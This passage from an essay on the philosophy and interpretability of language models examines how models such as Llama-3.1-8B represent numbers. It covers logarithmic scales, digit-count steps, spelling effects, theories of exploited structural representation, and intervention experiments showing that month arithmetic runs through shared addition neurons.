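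Cacioli also tested whether this geometry affects the models' answers, by asking them to compare quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" while pushing their internal vectors along a direction for size. At layer 5 of Llama, the push changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points, four times as much as a push in a random direction. At layer 23, where the distances fitted a logarithm best, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random push. Cacioli notes that 26 examples are too few to determine a direction in 4,096 dimensions, and that later layers may use size in a way that a push in one direction doesn't disturb. Still, a good logarithmic fit is evidently a poor guide to where the model compares numbers.

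Cacioli also concluded that Mistral has the scale but can't use it, because the model scored 50% when asked which of two numerals was larger. That conclusion is probably wrong, since the same model scored at least 99.9% on a similar task in a later study by Cacioli. The wording of the first test may have caused the low score.

### A step at 10 and another at 100

The later study, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), tested whether the number of digits in a numeral affects the learned scale. It compared a smooth logarithmic scale with one that adds a fixed extra distance between numbers with different digit counts. The second scale fitted better in every upper layer of all six models. For numbers from 4 to 20, the step at 10 explained another 5 to 27% of the variation in distance, depending on the model. Moving from 9 to 10 changed the vector 1.4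 to 2.3 times as much as nearby steps did.

The improvement was several times larger at 100, for numbers from 70 to 130. Part of that increase comes from the test itself, because these numbers barely differ in logarithmic size, which leaves more for the step to explain. But there was almost no such step at 150, where the number of digits doesn't change.

Llama 3 reads 99 and 100 as single symbols, so the extra digit in 100 isn't visible in its input. Yet its vectors also have the step between 99 and 100. The model must have learned from text to group numbers below 100 separately from numbers from 100 upwards, perhaps because people use two-digit and three-digit numbers in different contexts.

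If frequency alone shaped the scale, a very common number such as 100 would stand apart from both 99 and 101, but the best-fitting model puts 100 and 101 in the same group. The step at 15, which Cacioli measured as a control, is a further hint against frequency. Dehaene and Mehler found 15 to be one of the unusually frequent reference numbers, yet the step there was about the same size as its neighbours. Neither result rules out a smaller influence of frequency, because Cacioli designed the tests to find a boundary between two groups, not a single number that differs from those around it.

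### Spelling and judgments of similarity

Marjieh and colleagues studied what models say about numbers, which also let them include models whose internal vectors are not public. They asked six models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, and tried to predict the ratings from edit distance and from a numerical distance:

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|).

For positive numbers this is simply 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The distance is 0.5 between 10 and 20 and about 0.02 between 500 and 510. (They added a tiny constant to each number so that zero would have a logarithm.)

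In some prompts they wrapped each number in int() or str(), which programmers use to mark something as a whole number or as a string of characters. The table gives the average share of the variation in the ratings that each distance explains:

| Prompt | Numerical distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| int() | 65% | 16% | 72% |
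| str() | 41% | 31% | 62% |

The shares for the two distances overlap because the distances are correlated. When plain numerical differences replaced the ratio-based distance, the two distances together explained only 57%. So the ratings follow ratios better than differences, and spelling has some influence even when the prompt marks the items as whole numbers.

Writing the numbers in an unfamiliar base made spelling more important. In base 4 instead of base 10, the share explained by numerical distance fell from 78% to 34% for Llama-3.1-70B, while the share for edit distance rose from 11% to 37%. GPT-4o changed in the same direction but less sharply, and edit distance also mattered in base 8. Fifteen is 33 in base 4 and sixteen is 100, so a model has to convert these numerals before it can treat them as neighbours. A model that converts them badly must rely mostly on their spelling, however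 it handles ordinary numbers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained to read numerical distance had a correlation of 0.92 with that distance and 0.39 with edit distance. A probe trained on edit distance had a correlation of 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with numerical distance. The model's vectors therefore contain information about both kinds of distance, though the probes didn't separate them cleanly.

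Mixing quantity with spelling can lead to wrong choices. In one version of Marjieh and colleagues' test-tube problem, the target was 331 and the options were 231, which changes only the first digit, and 357, which keeps the first digit and changes the rest. The right answer is 357. Llama-3.1-8B chose the similarly spelled option in 37% of such problems, Llama-3.1-70B in 11%, and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.41%. GPT-4o's ratings depended more on spelling than Llama-3.1-70B's did, yet it made far fewer mistakes, so a model can rate numbers partly by spelling and still choose by quantity when a task calls for it.

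Spelling influences embedding models more strongly. These models turn a whole text into one vector, which search engines can use to find texts with similar meanings. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, September 2026) compared 24 of them on random whole numbers and decimals between −1,000 and 1,000. In 19 models, similarity followed spelling more closely than numerical difference. For pairs of whole numbers, character edit distance predicted similarity better than numerical difference did in all 24. In two widely used models, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters".

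These results don't apply directly to the language models above. Developers train embedding models to place related texts close together, and shared digits help match dates or product codes. Opitz and Michail also measured quantity by plain differences, which may have understated its role, since ratios fitted the ratings much better in Marjieh and colleagues' work. Still, their results show that a recent model can represent numbers without arranging them mainly by size.

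### Quantity, ratio or frequency

One could read the compressed scale as a distorted map of quantity, as an accurate map of ratios, or as a reflection of how often people write each number. The first two readings differ only in what counts as an error. The scale puts 110 and 120 much closer together than 10 and 20, which is wrong if equal distances stand for equal differences but right if they stand for equal ratios.

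Telling these two readings apart takes a task in which difference and ratio give different answers, not more precise measurements of the vectors. For example, 46 is closer to 23 than to 75 by difference, but closer to 75 by ratio, and it shares no digit with either. The choice among 331, 231 and 357 doesn't help, because 357 is closer to 331 by both measures. Llama's accuracy in Cacioli's comparisons rose from 75% when one quantity was 5% larger to 89% when it was three times as large, but this doesn't separate the readings either. On both, noise on a compressed scale makes numbers hard to tell apart when their ratio is close to 1.

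Patterns of word use could also explain a scale that follows ratios. Rinaldi and Marelli found that people use number words more similarly when the ratio between the numbers is closer to 1, so a scale that tracks ratios also roughly tracks similarity of usage. This explanation differs from the claim that the scale reflects how often each number word appears.

Plain frequency is easier to test, because it makes unusual predictions about round numbers. The table measures rarity in the same way as the bent number line did:

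| What the distance follows | 99 to 100 | 100 to 101 | 99 to 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Logarithm of size | 0.0044 | 0.0043 | 0.0087 |
| Number of digits | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Edit distance | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Rarity | 1.23 | 1.54 | 0.31 |

Only frequency would put 99 and 101 closer to each other than either is to 100, because both are rarer than 100. Numbers around 250 would make a cleaner test, since 249, 250 and 251 all have three digits but people write 250 far more often. If 250 stood well apart from both neighbours, and 300 and 750 did the same, frequency would explain part of the scale that size cannot. If these numbers instead sat evenly between their neighbours, the effect of frequency would be small, and the choice between quantity and ratio would depend on what the model does with the scale.

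## Do use and training history settle which structure is represented?

Structural resemblances are easy to find, as Newman's objection showed, so several philosophers hold that a resemblance gives an internal state its content only if the system exploits it, or relies on it to succeed at something. To apply this to a language model, we need to know what its later layers do with the number vectors, and what counts as success for a system that only reads and writes text.

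### A map in the rat's brain

The standard example is place cells, which are neurons in the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. Each cell fires when the rat is in one particular place. Together the cells accurately indicate where the rat is, but Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argues that this alone doesn't make them a map. The rat could use each cell separately, for example to learn that pulling a lever in one corner brings food.

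A rat's place cells form a map because cells for nearby places tend to activate one another. When the rat is resting or about to set off, the cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes. On Shea's simplified account, the rat runs through several sequences that lead to food and follows the one that finishes soonest. This works because, with nearby places linked in this way, a quick sequence corresponds to a short route.

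Shea calls a correspondence exploitable if the system's processing responds systematically to the relation among its internal states and the matching relation outside the system matters to its tasks. Such a correspondence determines what the states represent if it also helps explain how the system came to perform those tasks, or how it performs them from many different starting points.

Many correspondences fail this test, as Shea argued in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014). Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. We can define a relation among the three calls that matches how high off the ground each predator usually is. But a monkey that hears the eagle call reacts to it without comparing it with the other two, so the calls don't represent height.

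In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) make a similar point about a thermostat. Its metal strip bends as the room warms, so similar temperatures produce similar shapes. But the thermostat would work just as well if the shape for 33 degrees were closer to the shape for 17 than to the shape for 34, as long as each shape still switched the furnace correctly. A rat would plan bad routes if the relations among its place cells were scrambled in this way.

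The arrangement of number vectors could affect what a model computes, or it could have no effect. Suppose the later layers responded separately to each of a thousand number vectors, like a table with a thousand rows. We could then shuffle the vectors and reorder the table to match without changing the model's behavior, so the circles and lines the vectors form would have no effect. They would matter if one operation worked for every number, for example if rotating a circle by a fixed angle always added 3.

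### Similarity as a cause of success

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski hold that an exploited similarity is a cause of success. They use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which one variable causes another if changing only the first would, in some circumstances, change the second. Slightly distorting the relations among a rat's place cells should make the rat slightly worse at finding food, and a larger distortion should do more harm. They expect this to hold only within limits, because a very detailed map can take more effort to build and use than it is worth. A compressed scale of size could therefore still be an exploited map of quantity.

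The bent number line shows how this differs from choosing the best fit. If the later layers treat numbers further along the line as larger, and the task is to pick the larger of two numbers, the model gets 16 of the 21 pairs right. Rearranging the seven numbers by size would raise its score to 21. If the later layers instead treat numbers further along the line as rarer, and the task is to pick the rarer of two numbers, the model gets all 21 pairs right, and the same rearrangement would lower its score to 16.

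In the first case, the model's success depends on the line's similarity to size. The line therefore represents size, with errors on five pairs, even though it matches frequency perfectly. The best-fit rule couldn't count these as errors.

### Causal sensitivity and success relevance

Williams applies this approach to language models and raises a worry about by-products. The distances between a model's vectors for colour words partly match how similar the colours look, but people also use the words for similar colours in similar ways. If the model relies only on the match with usage, the match with the colours is a by-product. The same worry applies to the learned scale of size, since the use of number words also follows ratios.

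Williams divides exploitation into two conditions. Causal sensitivity requires later processing to respond to the relation among the internal states. Success relevance requires the system's success to depend on how well that relation matches the external structure.

Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capital cities as possible evidence of causal sensitivity. When a model was asked about Poland, one of its layers added a vector that changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same vector in runs about other countries, and it changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". It had no effect in 37% of cases. Where it worked, the model seemed to rely on a constant offset between countries and capitals, which is a relation between vectors.

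Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a relation between vectors can represent something only if some operation in the network exploits that relation. Attention can do this in a Transformer, because it compares token vectors using inner products to determine how much information to pass between them. Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which have no operation for computing relations between the word vectors.

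However, the presence of attention doesn't show that a model uses its number geometry. Attention compares only tokens already in the text, so in "6 + 8 =" it can compare 6 with 8 but not with 14. The comparison also depends on learned weights, which may not preserve the line or circle in which the numbers are arranged.

### What counts as success

Success relevance is harder to apply, because we can describe the same output as an answer to a question or as a prediction of text. Williams asks us to suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Few people have heard the news, and most still write "Warsaw". A model that hasn't been retrained also answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

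Williams chooses between these descriptions by looking at the model's history. He follows Shea, who holds that a system's tasks depend on what made its behaviour persist, which can be evolution or learning from feedback. A frog snaps at small black things that fly past, and the habit survived because many of them were flies. Catching flies is therefore the frog's task, and catching some other small black thing is a failure.

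For a language model, the relevant history is its training. Williams argues that training on text reinforces likely continuations, whether or not they are true. With human feedback, people compare the model's responses, and their preferences train a second network that scores further responses. If the raters prefer accurate answers, the model learns to give answers because they are accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière take a similar view in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, requiring that an internal state carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long causal chain, and that training selected the state because it carried this information.

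This affects how we should score experiments. Chen and colleagues pushed two models' internal vectors for cities away from the cities' true coordinates and found that the models became worse at naming the right country. But these models had learned only to predict text, so Williams thinks the researchers should have measured how likely the answers were rather than how accurate. Williams also suggests improving the match to the world and the match to text separately, to see which helps more. In the *Mind & Language* version of the paper, Williams presents content about the world as a real possibility but argues that it depends on ruling out more modest readings.

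### Three ways to train on a product

An invented mistake shows how the standards differ for numbers. Suppose that 70% of the texts that mention 17 × 24 give the product as 398, and 30% give the correct answer, 408. When a model learns to predict text, its penalty at each step is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If each answer is a single token, the average penalty for this product is

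−0.7 ln p(398) − 0.3 ln p(408),

which is lowest when the model gives 398 a probability of 0.7 and 408 a probability of 0.3. A model that always answered 408 would do worse.

When models are trained on human feedback, raters who work out the product will prefer 408, but others may prefer whichever answer has the more convincing explanation. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning therefore directs a model's representations towards human beliefs rather than the world. This seems partly right for arithmetic. If all the raters believed the product was 398, they would reward that answer, but a rater who used a calculator would have a belief that depends on the product itself.

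Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Williams's account extends to this case. If the program gives a reward of 1 for the correct product and 0 for anything else, the average reward is p(408), which is highest when the model always answers 408, regardless of how often people write 398. Of the three kinds of training, this one gives the best reason to say that the model's task is to get the arithmetic right.

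Rewarding correct answers still doesn't separate numbers from numerals. A checker that looks for the characters "408" rewards a particular numeral, while one that also accepts 408.0 and "four hundred and eight" rewards the value. Many checkers also rely on an answer key, so training rewards any mistakes in the key. The reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't show which internal structure produced that answer. A model could get the answer right by running a calculator program, and would then need little number geometry of its own.

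Further training might also change what a structure represents without changing the structure. Suppose training on checked answers made a model more likely to use its existing number line to compare sizes, but left the line itself unchanged. The line could then gain a new function, and two models with identical number vectors could represent different things.

### Predicting text by adding

A model trained only on text does not necessarily represent only text. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call a closely related inference the redescription fallacy, because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. The objective determines which outputs count as right, but not how the model produces them.

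There are 810 billion ways to add one six-digit number to another, far more than any training text contains, so for most of these sums a model can't look up which answer usually follows. People who write down such a sum mostly get it right, so the best way to predict their answer is to add. A structure that tracks true sums could therefore exist because it helps the model predict text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively make a similar argument about board games. Models trained only to predict legal moves develop internal states that track the positions on the board, and these states affect the models' output. They think text prediction is most likely to produce states about something beyond the text in formally constrained domains such as board games. Addition seems to be another such domain.

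Mistakes in the text don't remove the need for arithmetic either. Suppose a model is continuing the homework of a child who always forgets to carry. The child will write 68 + 57 = 115, so the model should predict 115. It might work out the true sum, 125, and subtract 10, or it might copy the child's method and never represent 125. Williams describes a model that does something like the first, starting from the true capital of a country and adjusting its answer to imitate someone who is bad at geography. We could learn which method a model uses only by examining its processing.

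*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* takes the opposite view, that the internal vectors of models trained only on text represent co-occurrence statistics. This view is plausible for some uses of numbers. After "a crowd of about", 100 is a better guess than 103 because people write it more often. The view is less plausible for a six-digit sum that nobody has written down, because its terms have never occurred together. One could say that the model represents what a writer would put, but a careful writer would put the correct sum.

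### Success that depends on a necessary truth

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski consider the objection that the structure of the map causes the rat's success, and that similarity to the maze adds nothing. They answer that the effect of changing the map depends on the maze. The same change can help in one maze and do harm in another, and if the maze changes along with the map, the rat can do as well as before. Unlike mazes and capitals, though, the sum of 6 and 8 could not have been different. If we can change only the vectors, their arrangement and their similarity to arithmetic always change together, so the objection still applies to arithmetic.

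A similar problem affects theories based on information. A message carries information by ruling out alternatives, so one that was certain in advance carries −log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Since 6 + 8 = 14 is certain, it is unclear how an internal state could carry information about it. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a related problem about people in 1973. If knowledge requires a causal connection with what we know, it is hard to see how anyone knows about numbers, which don't cause anything.

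Part of the difficulty disappears when we consider a particular use. The sum of 6 and 8 can't vary, but the sum a model has to find varies with the prompt, which may ask for 6 + 8 or 6 + 9. A state that stands for 14 in the first case rules out 13 and 15, which would be right for other prompts, so it can carry information about the answer to the current problem. This doesn't help with the structure of addition itself, which is the same for every prompt.

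We can also change the task instead of the arithmetic. On a ring of ten places, moving 4 places and then 8 ends at 2, which is the last digit of 4 + 8. If the task is instead to find the remainder of 4 + 8 after division by 7, the answer is 5, which a ring of seven would give but the ring of ten does not. The same vectors therefore help with one task and not the other, much as the same map suits one maze and not another. The parallel isn't exact, because the rat's task stays the same when the maze changes, but it is enough to show that success depends on a match between the ring and a particular mathematical structure.

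Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to cite something that could have been different. In an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 isn't divisible by three. This fact explains her failure, though no one could have changed it. Shea's theory requires a correspondence that explains success, so it seems to allow explanations of this kind. Shea uses a mathematical example himself without raising the problem. Nothing in the sounds of the number words puts them in order, but once a child has memorised the counting sequence, each word tends to call up the next, and the child can use this as a stand-in for the successor relation.

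The other candidates are easier to vary. In base eight we would write fourteen as 16, and writers could start to prefer 103 to 100 as a round figure. A theory that required that a represented structure be able to vary in this way would exclude arithmetic before anyone examined a model, and would exclude it for people as well. But we can't accept arithmetic just because it never varies. It has to do better than the others on tasks where the candidates lead to different answers.

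### Which link in the chain

Arithmetic also reaches a model only indirectly. People calculate and write down the results, and training on their text shapes the model's vectors. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that people are often in a similar position, since we can talk about many things we know only through what others have said. Coelho Mollo and Millière give quarks and ancient cities as examples. These cases show that a state can be about something at the far end of a long causal chain. But this chain also includes human practice and text, so a theory needs a reason to choose arithmetic, the practice or the text as the content.

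Shea's condition for content rules out a correspondence that explains success only because its target also corresponds to something else, which is what causes the success. If a model's vectors matched arithmetic, but only their match with text explained the model's success, arithmetic would not count as their content. Training on text prediction does seem to favour text, because the feedback comes from the token that appears next, whereas the frog's feedback comes from eating the fly.

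But Shea allows a correspondence to explain either how a behaviour became established or how the system succeeds across varied conditions. For addition learned from text, these two explanations may involve different correspondences. The model's ability became established because its outputs matched the tokens in the training text. It succeeds on new sums because its procedure and the writer's both follow the rules of addition, so explaining that success requires no statistic about the new sum. For the preference for 100 after "about", both explanations depend on the text.

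One response is to accept that the content is indeterminate between some of the links. This does little harm when the same things count as errors whichever of those links the state represents. That is true of numbers and their numerals in addition, so it may not matter whether a state represents the sum or the numeral for the sum. But in the invented case of 17 × 24, the usual answer in text differs from the true product, so a state that stands for 398 is correct on one reading and wrong on the other. Accepting indeterminacy there would leave no answer to whether the model has made a mistake.

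Different parts of a model may also have different contents. Mallory argues against looking for a single kind of representation in a network, and distinguishes features stored as directions from relations that attention computes. In the example of the child's homework, a middle layer might represent the true sum, 125, while the last layer represents 115 as the likely next token. Both could be accurate, because they are used for different things. The same vectors could also serve different tasks in different prompts, which would fit Cummins's view that a target belongs to a use.

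Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the contents of a model's states may not match any human concept. For numbers, one candidate is the blend of a number's size and how common it is, which made error impossible under the best-fit rule. Requiring that the model use the blend makes it less arbitrary, because some operation must read it and the model must do better when it is right. For instance, to predict how a reporter will describe a crowd of 99, a model needs a number that is both close to 99 and common in writing, such as 100.

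## Which structure does a model use when it calculates?

Causal interventions can show whether a model relies on a particular circle or line when it calculates. Feucht and colleagues used them and found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a ring but doesn't move around the ring to work out what comes six months after August. Instead, the model adds 6 and 8 with the neurons it uses for ordinary sums, gets 14, and converts 14 to February.

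### Adding with waves

Earlier work had shown that models can add with periodic features. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums and converted each layer's contribution into a score for every possible answer. For 15 + 93, some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. Slow waves give the rough size of the answer, and fast waves pick out the exact number. For example, if the slow waves narrow a sum down to between 10 and 18, five candidates remain if it is even, and only 14 also has a remainder of 4 after division by 5.

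Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without extra training on sums. They describe each number's vector as a helix, which combines a coordinate that grows with the number and circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add b to a, the model turns each of a's circles by the angle for b, which requires multiplying parts of the two vectors:

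cos(2π(a + b)/T) = cos(2πa/T) cos(2πb/T) − sin(2πa/T) sin(2πb/T)

On the circle of period 10, 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. Their angles add up to 504 degrees, which is a full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 4.

When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's vector in GPT-J with its fitted helix, the helix had 86% of the real vector's effect at the best layer. A polynomial curve with equally many terms had 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not work, which partly answers the worry that a curve could be fitted to vectors with thousands of coordinates whatever order the numbers were in. But the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the vectors on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so the model may use further structure there. They also chose period 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten, so its presence in the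 helix is weak evidence that the model favours base ten.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that models use the rings themselves to calculate with weekdays and months. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions like "Four months from January is", moved the vector for January to another month's place on the ring, and replaced the rest of the vector with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. They called the rings "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. GPT-2 has the same rings but answered only 10 of 144 month questions correctly, so having a ring isn't enough for a model to calculate correctly.

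The experiment shows that later layers read the month from the plane that contains the ring, but not that they calculate by moving around it. The results would be the same if the later layers used a table with one entry for each of the twelve positions, in which case the order of the months on the ring wouldn't matter.

### Swapping part of one run into another

Feucht and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock. For offsets of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. It also correctly answered 97% of sums of two numbers up to 100.

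Their main method, the interchange intervention, uses two prompts. They run the model on "six months after October" and record its vector at the last token, where it produces the answer. They then run it on "two months after April", pause at the same point, overwrite part of the vector with the recorded values, and let the model continue. If the overwritten part contains the starting month, the model should output December, two months after October. If it contains the offset, the model should output October, six months after April. If it contains the finished answer, the model should output April, the answer to the first prompt.

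To find the right part of the vector, they used an optimisation procedure called distributed alignment search. It looks for a few directions along which the swap produces the expected answer. If the columns of R are these directions, h is the vector in the second run and h′ is the recorded vector, the new vector is

h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh).

This changes h only along the chosen directions. For months, eight directions out of 4,096 were enough. In tests on prompt pairs that the search hadn't used, swapping the starting month worked 93% of the time, swapping the offset 98%, and swapping the answer 85%.

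These swaps also show that the model does the calculation in the layer 18 MLP. Each layer contains an MLP, a block of neurons that processes one token's vector at a time. Just before the layer 18 MLP, the starting month and the offset can be swapped separately. Just after it, swapping the starting month succeeds about 80 percentage points less often, and swapping the answer starts to work. The same change happens at layer 18 for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

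A ring of months is present at the month's own token throughout the layers, but the researchers couldn't reliably find a ring of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25. They looked only in the five directions in which the vectors vary most and could have missed a fainter ring, so swaps between different tasks are better evidence.

### Fourteen on the way to February

If a model represents numbers the same way in month questions and sums, activations copied from one should work in the other. When Feucht and colleagues copied the part that represents the answer to "6 + 8 =" into a month question at layer 18, the model tended to answer February, which is month 14 if you keep counting past December. Swaps like this worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, they worked at least 40% of the time.

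In the other direction, copying from a month question into a sum made the model output the number the researchers expected, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. It never output a month. Month questions that sum to 3 and to 15 both have the answer March, but copying from them produced different numbers. A ring of months can't represent this difference because March has only one position on it.

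The swaps also showed that the model can add correctly and still give the wrong month. It often fails on questions like "twenty months after October", but in 63% of swaps from month questions it had answered wrongly, the copied part contained the correct sum, such as 30. In those cases, the model had failed to convert the sum to a month.

Its errors also fit this account. On a ring, the step from December to January is like any other, so "four months after November" should be no harder than "four months after January". With offsets from 1 to 24, the model answered every question correctly when the month's number plus the offset was at most 12, but only 55% when the sum was larger. Long offsets explain only part of this difference. For offsets up to 12, the reported accuracies imply that the model still got wrong about a third of the questions that passed December.

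This pattern is weaker evidence than the swaps, because accuracy depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt that Engels and colleagues used, the closely related Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, including nearly all those where the count ran past December. But when Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, it was right only 19% of the time.

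The conversion from 14 to February doesn't seem to be a general method for finding remainders either. Llama-3.1-8B does poorly when asked directly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24, even over the same range of sums. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model makes the conversion, so the ring of months could still be involved.

### Twenty-eight shared neurons

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP. They chose the neurons whose outputs overlapped most with the directions that carry the answer to a sum, then measured accuracy with either these neurons or all the others in that MLP switched off. The cyclic questions in the table have offsets of up to one cycle, and the unmodified model scored slightly differently from before.

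| Task | Unmodified | 28 neurons off | All others in the MLP off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The model still does better than chance without these neurons, so other parts must also contribute. But the same small group matters in all four tasks. Reversing the signs of the neurons' outputs does even more damage, reducing accuracy on addition to 3%.

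The neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron with period 10 responds similarly to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June, and seventeen hours after 16:00. In all three, the starting number ends in 6 and the offset ends in 7. Two other neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off just those two, some of the probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring answers, which have the opposite parity.

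Each neuron multiplies two values it computes from the incoming vector. At least for questions about hours, in 17 of the 28 neurons one value depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset. This fits the formula for rotating a point around a circle, which uses products of the two inputs.

Both models use fast waves to add, but GPT-2-XL seems to compute them in a different place. Zhou and colleagues could remove the fast waves from its MLPs without affecting its accuracy, because its attention layers did most of the remainder calculation.

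Feucht and colleagues also trained linear probes on sums alone to find the waves, then used the probes' directions to change the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. On average, this moved the answer to the intended target, but it worked much better on some prompts than others. It succeeded for most targets with "seven months after January" and largely failed with "three months after January".

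These results address the problem with the experiment on rings, which is that a table with one entry per month could also explain its outcome. Across several tasks, the neurons with period 10 respond similarly to numbers with the same last digit, so shuffling the numbers would disrupt them. An exploited correspondence requires this kind of use.

### Arithmetic in base ten

The ring of months resembles both the calendar and the co-occurrence statistics that can produce such a ring. If a state represents something only through resemblances the model uses, neither of these shows what the model represents while it adds, because the addition doesn't depend on the ring. The structure the model does use to add matches sums and has the periods of base-ten numerals.

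The influence of the numeral system is clearest in the answers that were too large by 100. The periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 all divide 100, so waves with these periods have the same values at 14 and 114. Using these waves, the model can only add modulo 100, which means keeping the last two digits. Base-ten numerals provide a reason to use 100 as the modulus, but arithmetic itself does not. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds because sums in these questions are always small.

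However, the model does not simply follow the written method of addition, which adds digits one column at a time and carries. "Six months after August" and its answer, "February", contain no digits, and Llama represents 14 as a single token. Groups of neurons in the same layer also compute remainders for several periods in parallel, and some of these, such as the remainder after division by 20, are not digits of the numeral.

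The model could be using base ten to represent numbers rather than numerals, just as beads grouped in tens on an abacus can stand for a number of coins. The result therefore supports both candidates in different respects, because the numeral system explains which periods the model uses and addition explains why they lead to the right answer. We can't yet tell whether the state for 14 stands for the number or its numeral, since it would be correct in the same cases here either way.

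Text statistics could still explain this calculation. The month ring's link with co-occurrence is irrelevant to it, but 14 is both the correct answer to 6 + 8 and the one people usually write. All the sums in the month questions are small and common, so a state that represents the true sum would match one that represents the usual written answer. However, the model uses the same neurons for many sums and several kinds of question, which is evidence against a simple record of which answer follows which sum.

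The model must also have learned the numbering of months from text, since August is the eighth month only because calendars start in January. The numbering of weekdays is less settled, because some calendars start on Sunday and others on Monday, and the results for weekdays are likewise messy. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday answers into sums, the numbers fitted best if Monday counted as 5. When they steered with the probes, the results were most consistent if Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. They say they don't understand the model's numbering, although the addition neurons clearly affect its answers about weekdays.

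### How much the interventions prove

An optimised search can find directions that control the answer even if the model doesn't normally use them. For calculations with months, the search could adjust eight directions with 4,096 coordinates each. That is 32,768 values, though fewer could vary freely because the directions had to be perpendicular, and the search had only 3,584 pairs of prompts to learn from. Tests on new pairs guard against directions that work only on the training examples, but directions the model doesn't normally use can still pass them.

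The swaps between tasks are a stronger check. Feucht and colleagues ran a separate search for each task, and none rewarded directions for turning a sum into a month or a month question into a number. An artificial set of directions would therefore be unlikely to turn 6 + 8 into February. The neuron experiments add support, but they are not fully independent because the search results guided the choice of neurons.

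The steering results are less convincing because the researchers had to make the waves ten times larger than normal. They take this, and the uneven results on individual prompts, as a sign that the waves at layer 18 don't fully override later processing. The experiment shows that these directions can change the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much the waves contribute at their normal size.

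The questions also asked only for a later month, day or hour, so the results may not apply to "four months before July" or to the number of months between July and September.

### Other uses for the ring

The ring may matter after the addition is finished. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) changed Llama-3.1-8B's vectors at layer 28, ten layers after the addition. When they moved the vector along the ring of weekdays, the most likely answer passed through the days in order, but moving it in a straight line between two days made the probability jump between days that weren't neighbours.

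When the model is unsure of the weekday, it puts most of the remaining probability on the days next to its answer, so its output probabilities also form a ring. Distances along this ring and the late ring have a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. The late ring may therefore help the model spread its probability over nearby answers, but showing that the model exploits the ring would also require evidence that this improves its predictions.

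When Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same prompts but changed the vector at layer 2, the answers changed in steps, as in their main experiment. They conclude that the smooth changes at layer 28 arise because its vectors translate almost directly into scores for the possible answers. The smooth changes are therefore compatible with a ring that shapes the output, but they aren't evidence that the model calculates by moving around one.

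They also tested whether positions between weekdays on the ring represent the time of day. After a phrase like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the vector for Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted time changed by about a minute at most. An equally large move in another direction, taken from the difference between early and late times, changed it by one to two hours. The model's prediction of the time therefore depends on this other direction rather than on the ring.

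### Newer models

Models other than Llama also have structure they don't use. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied seven models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. They gave the models questions that don't state the offset. For example, a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, and the model has to say which month is the same distance after May. It must work out the two-month gap before it can answer July.

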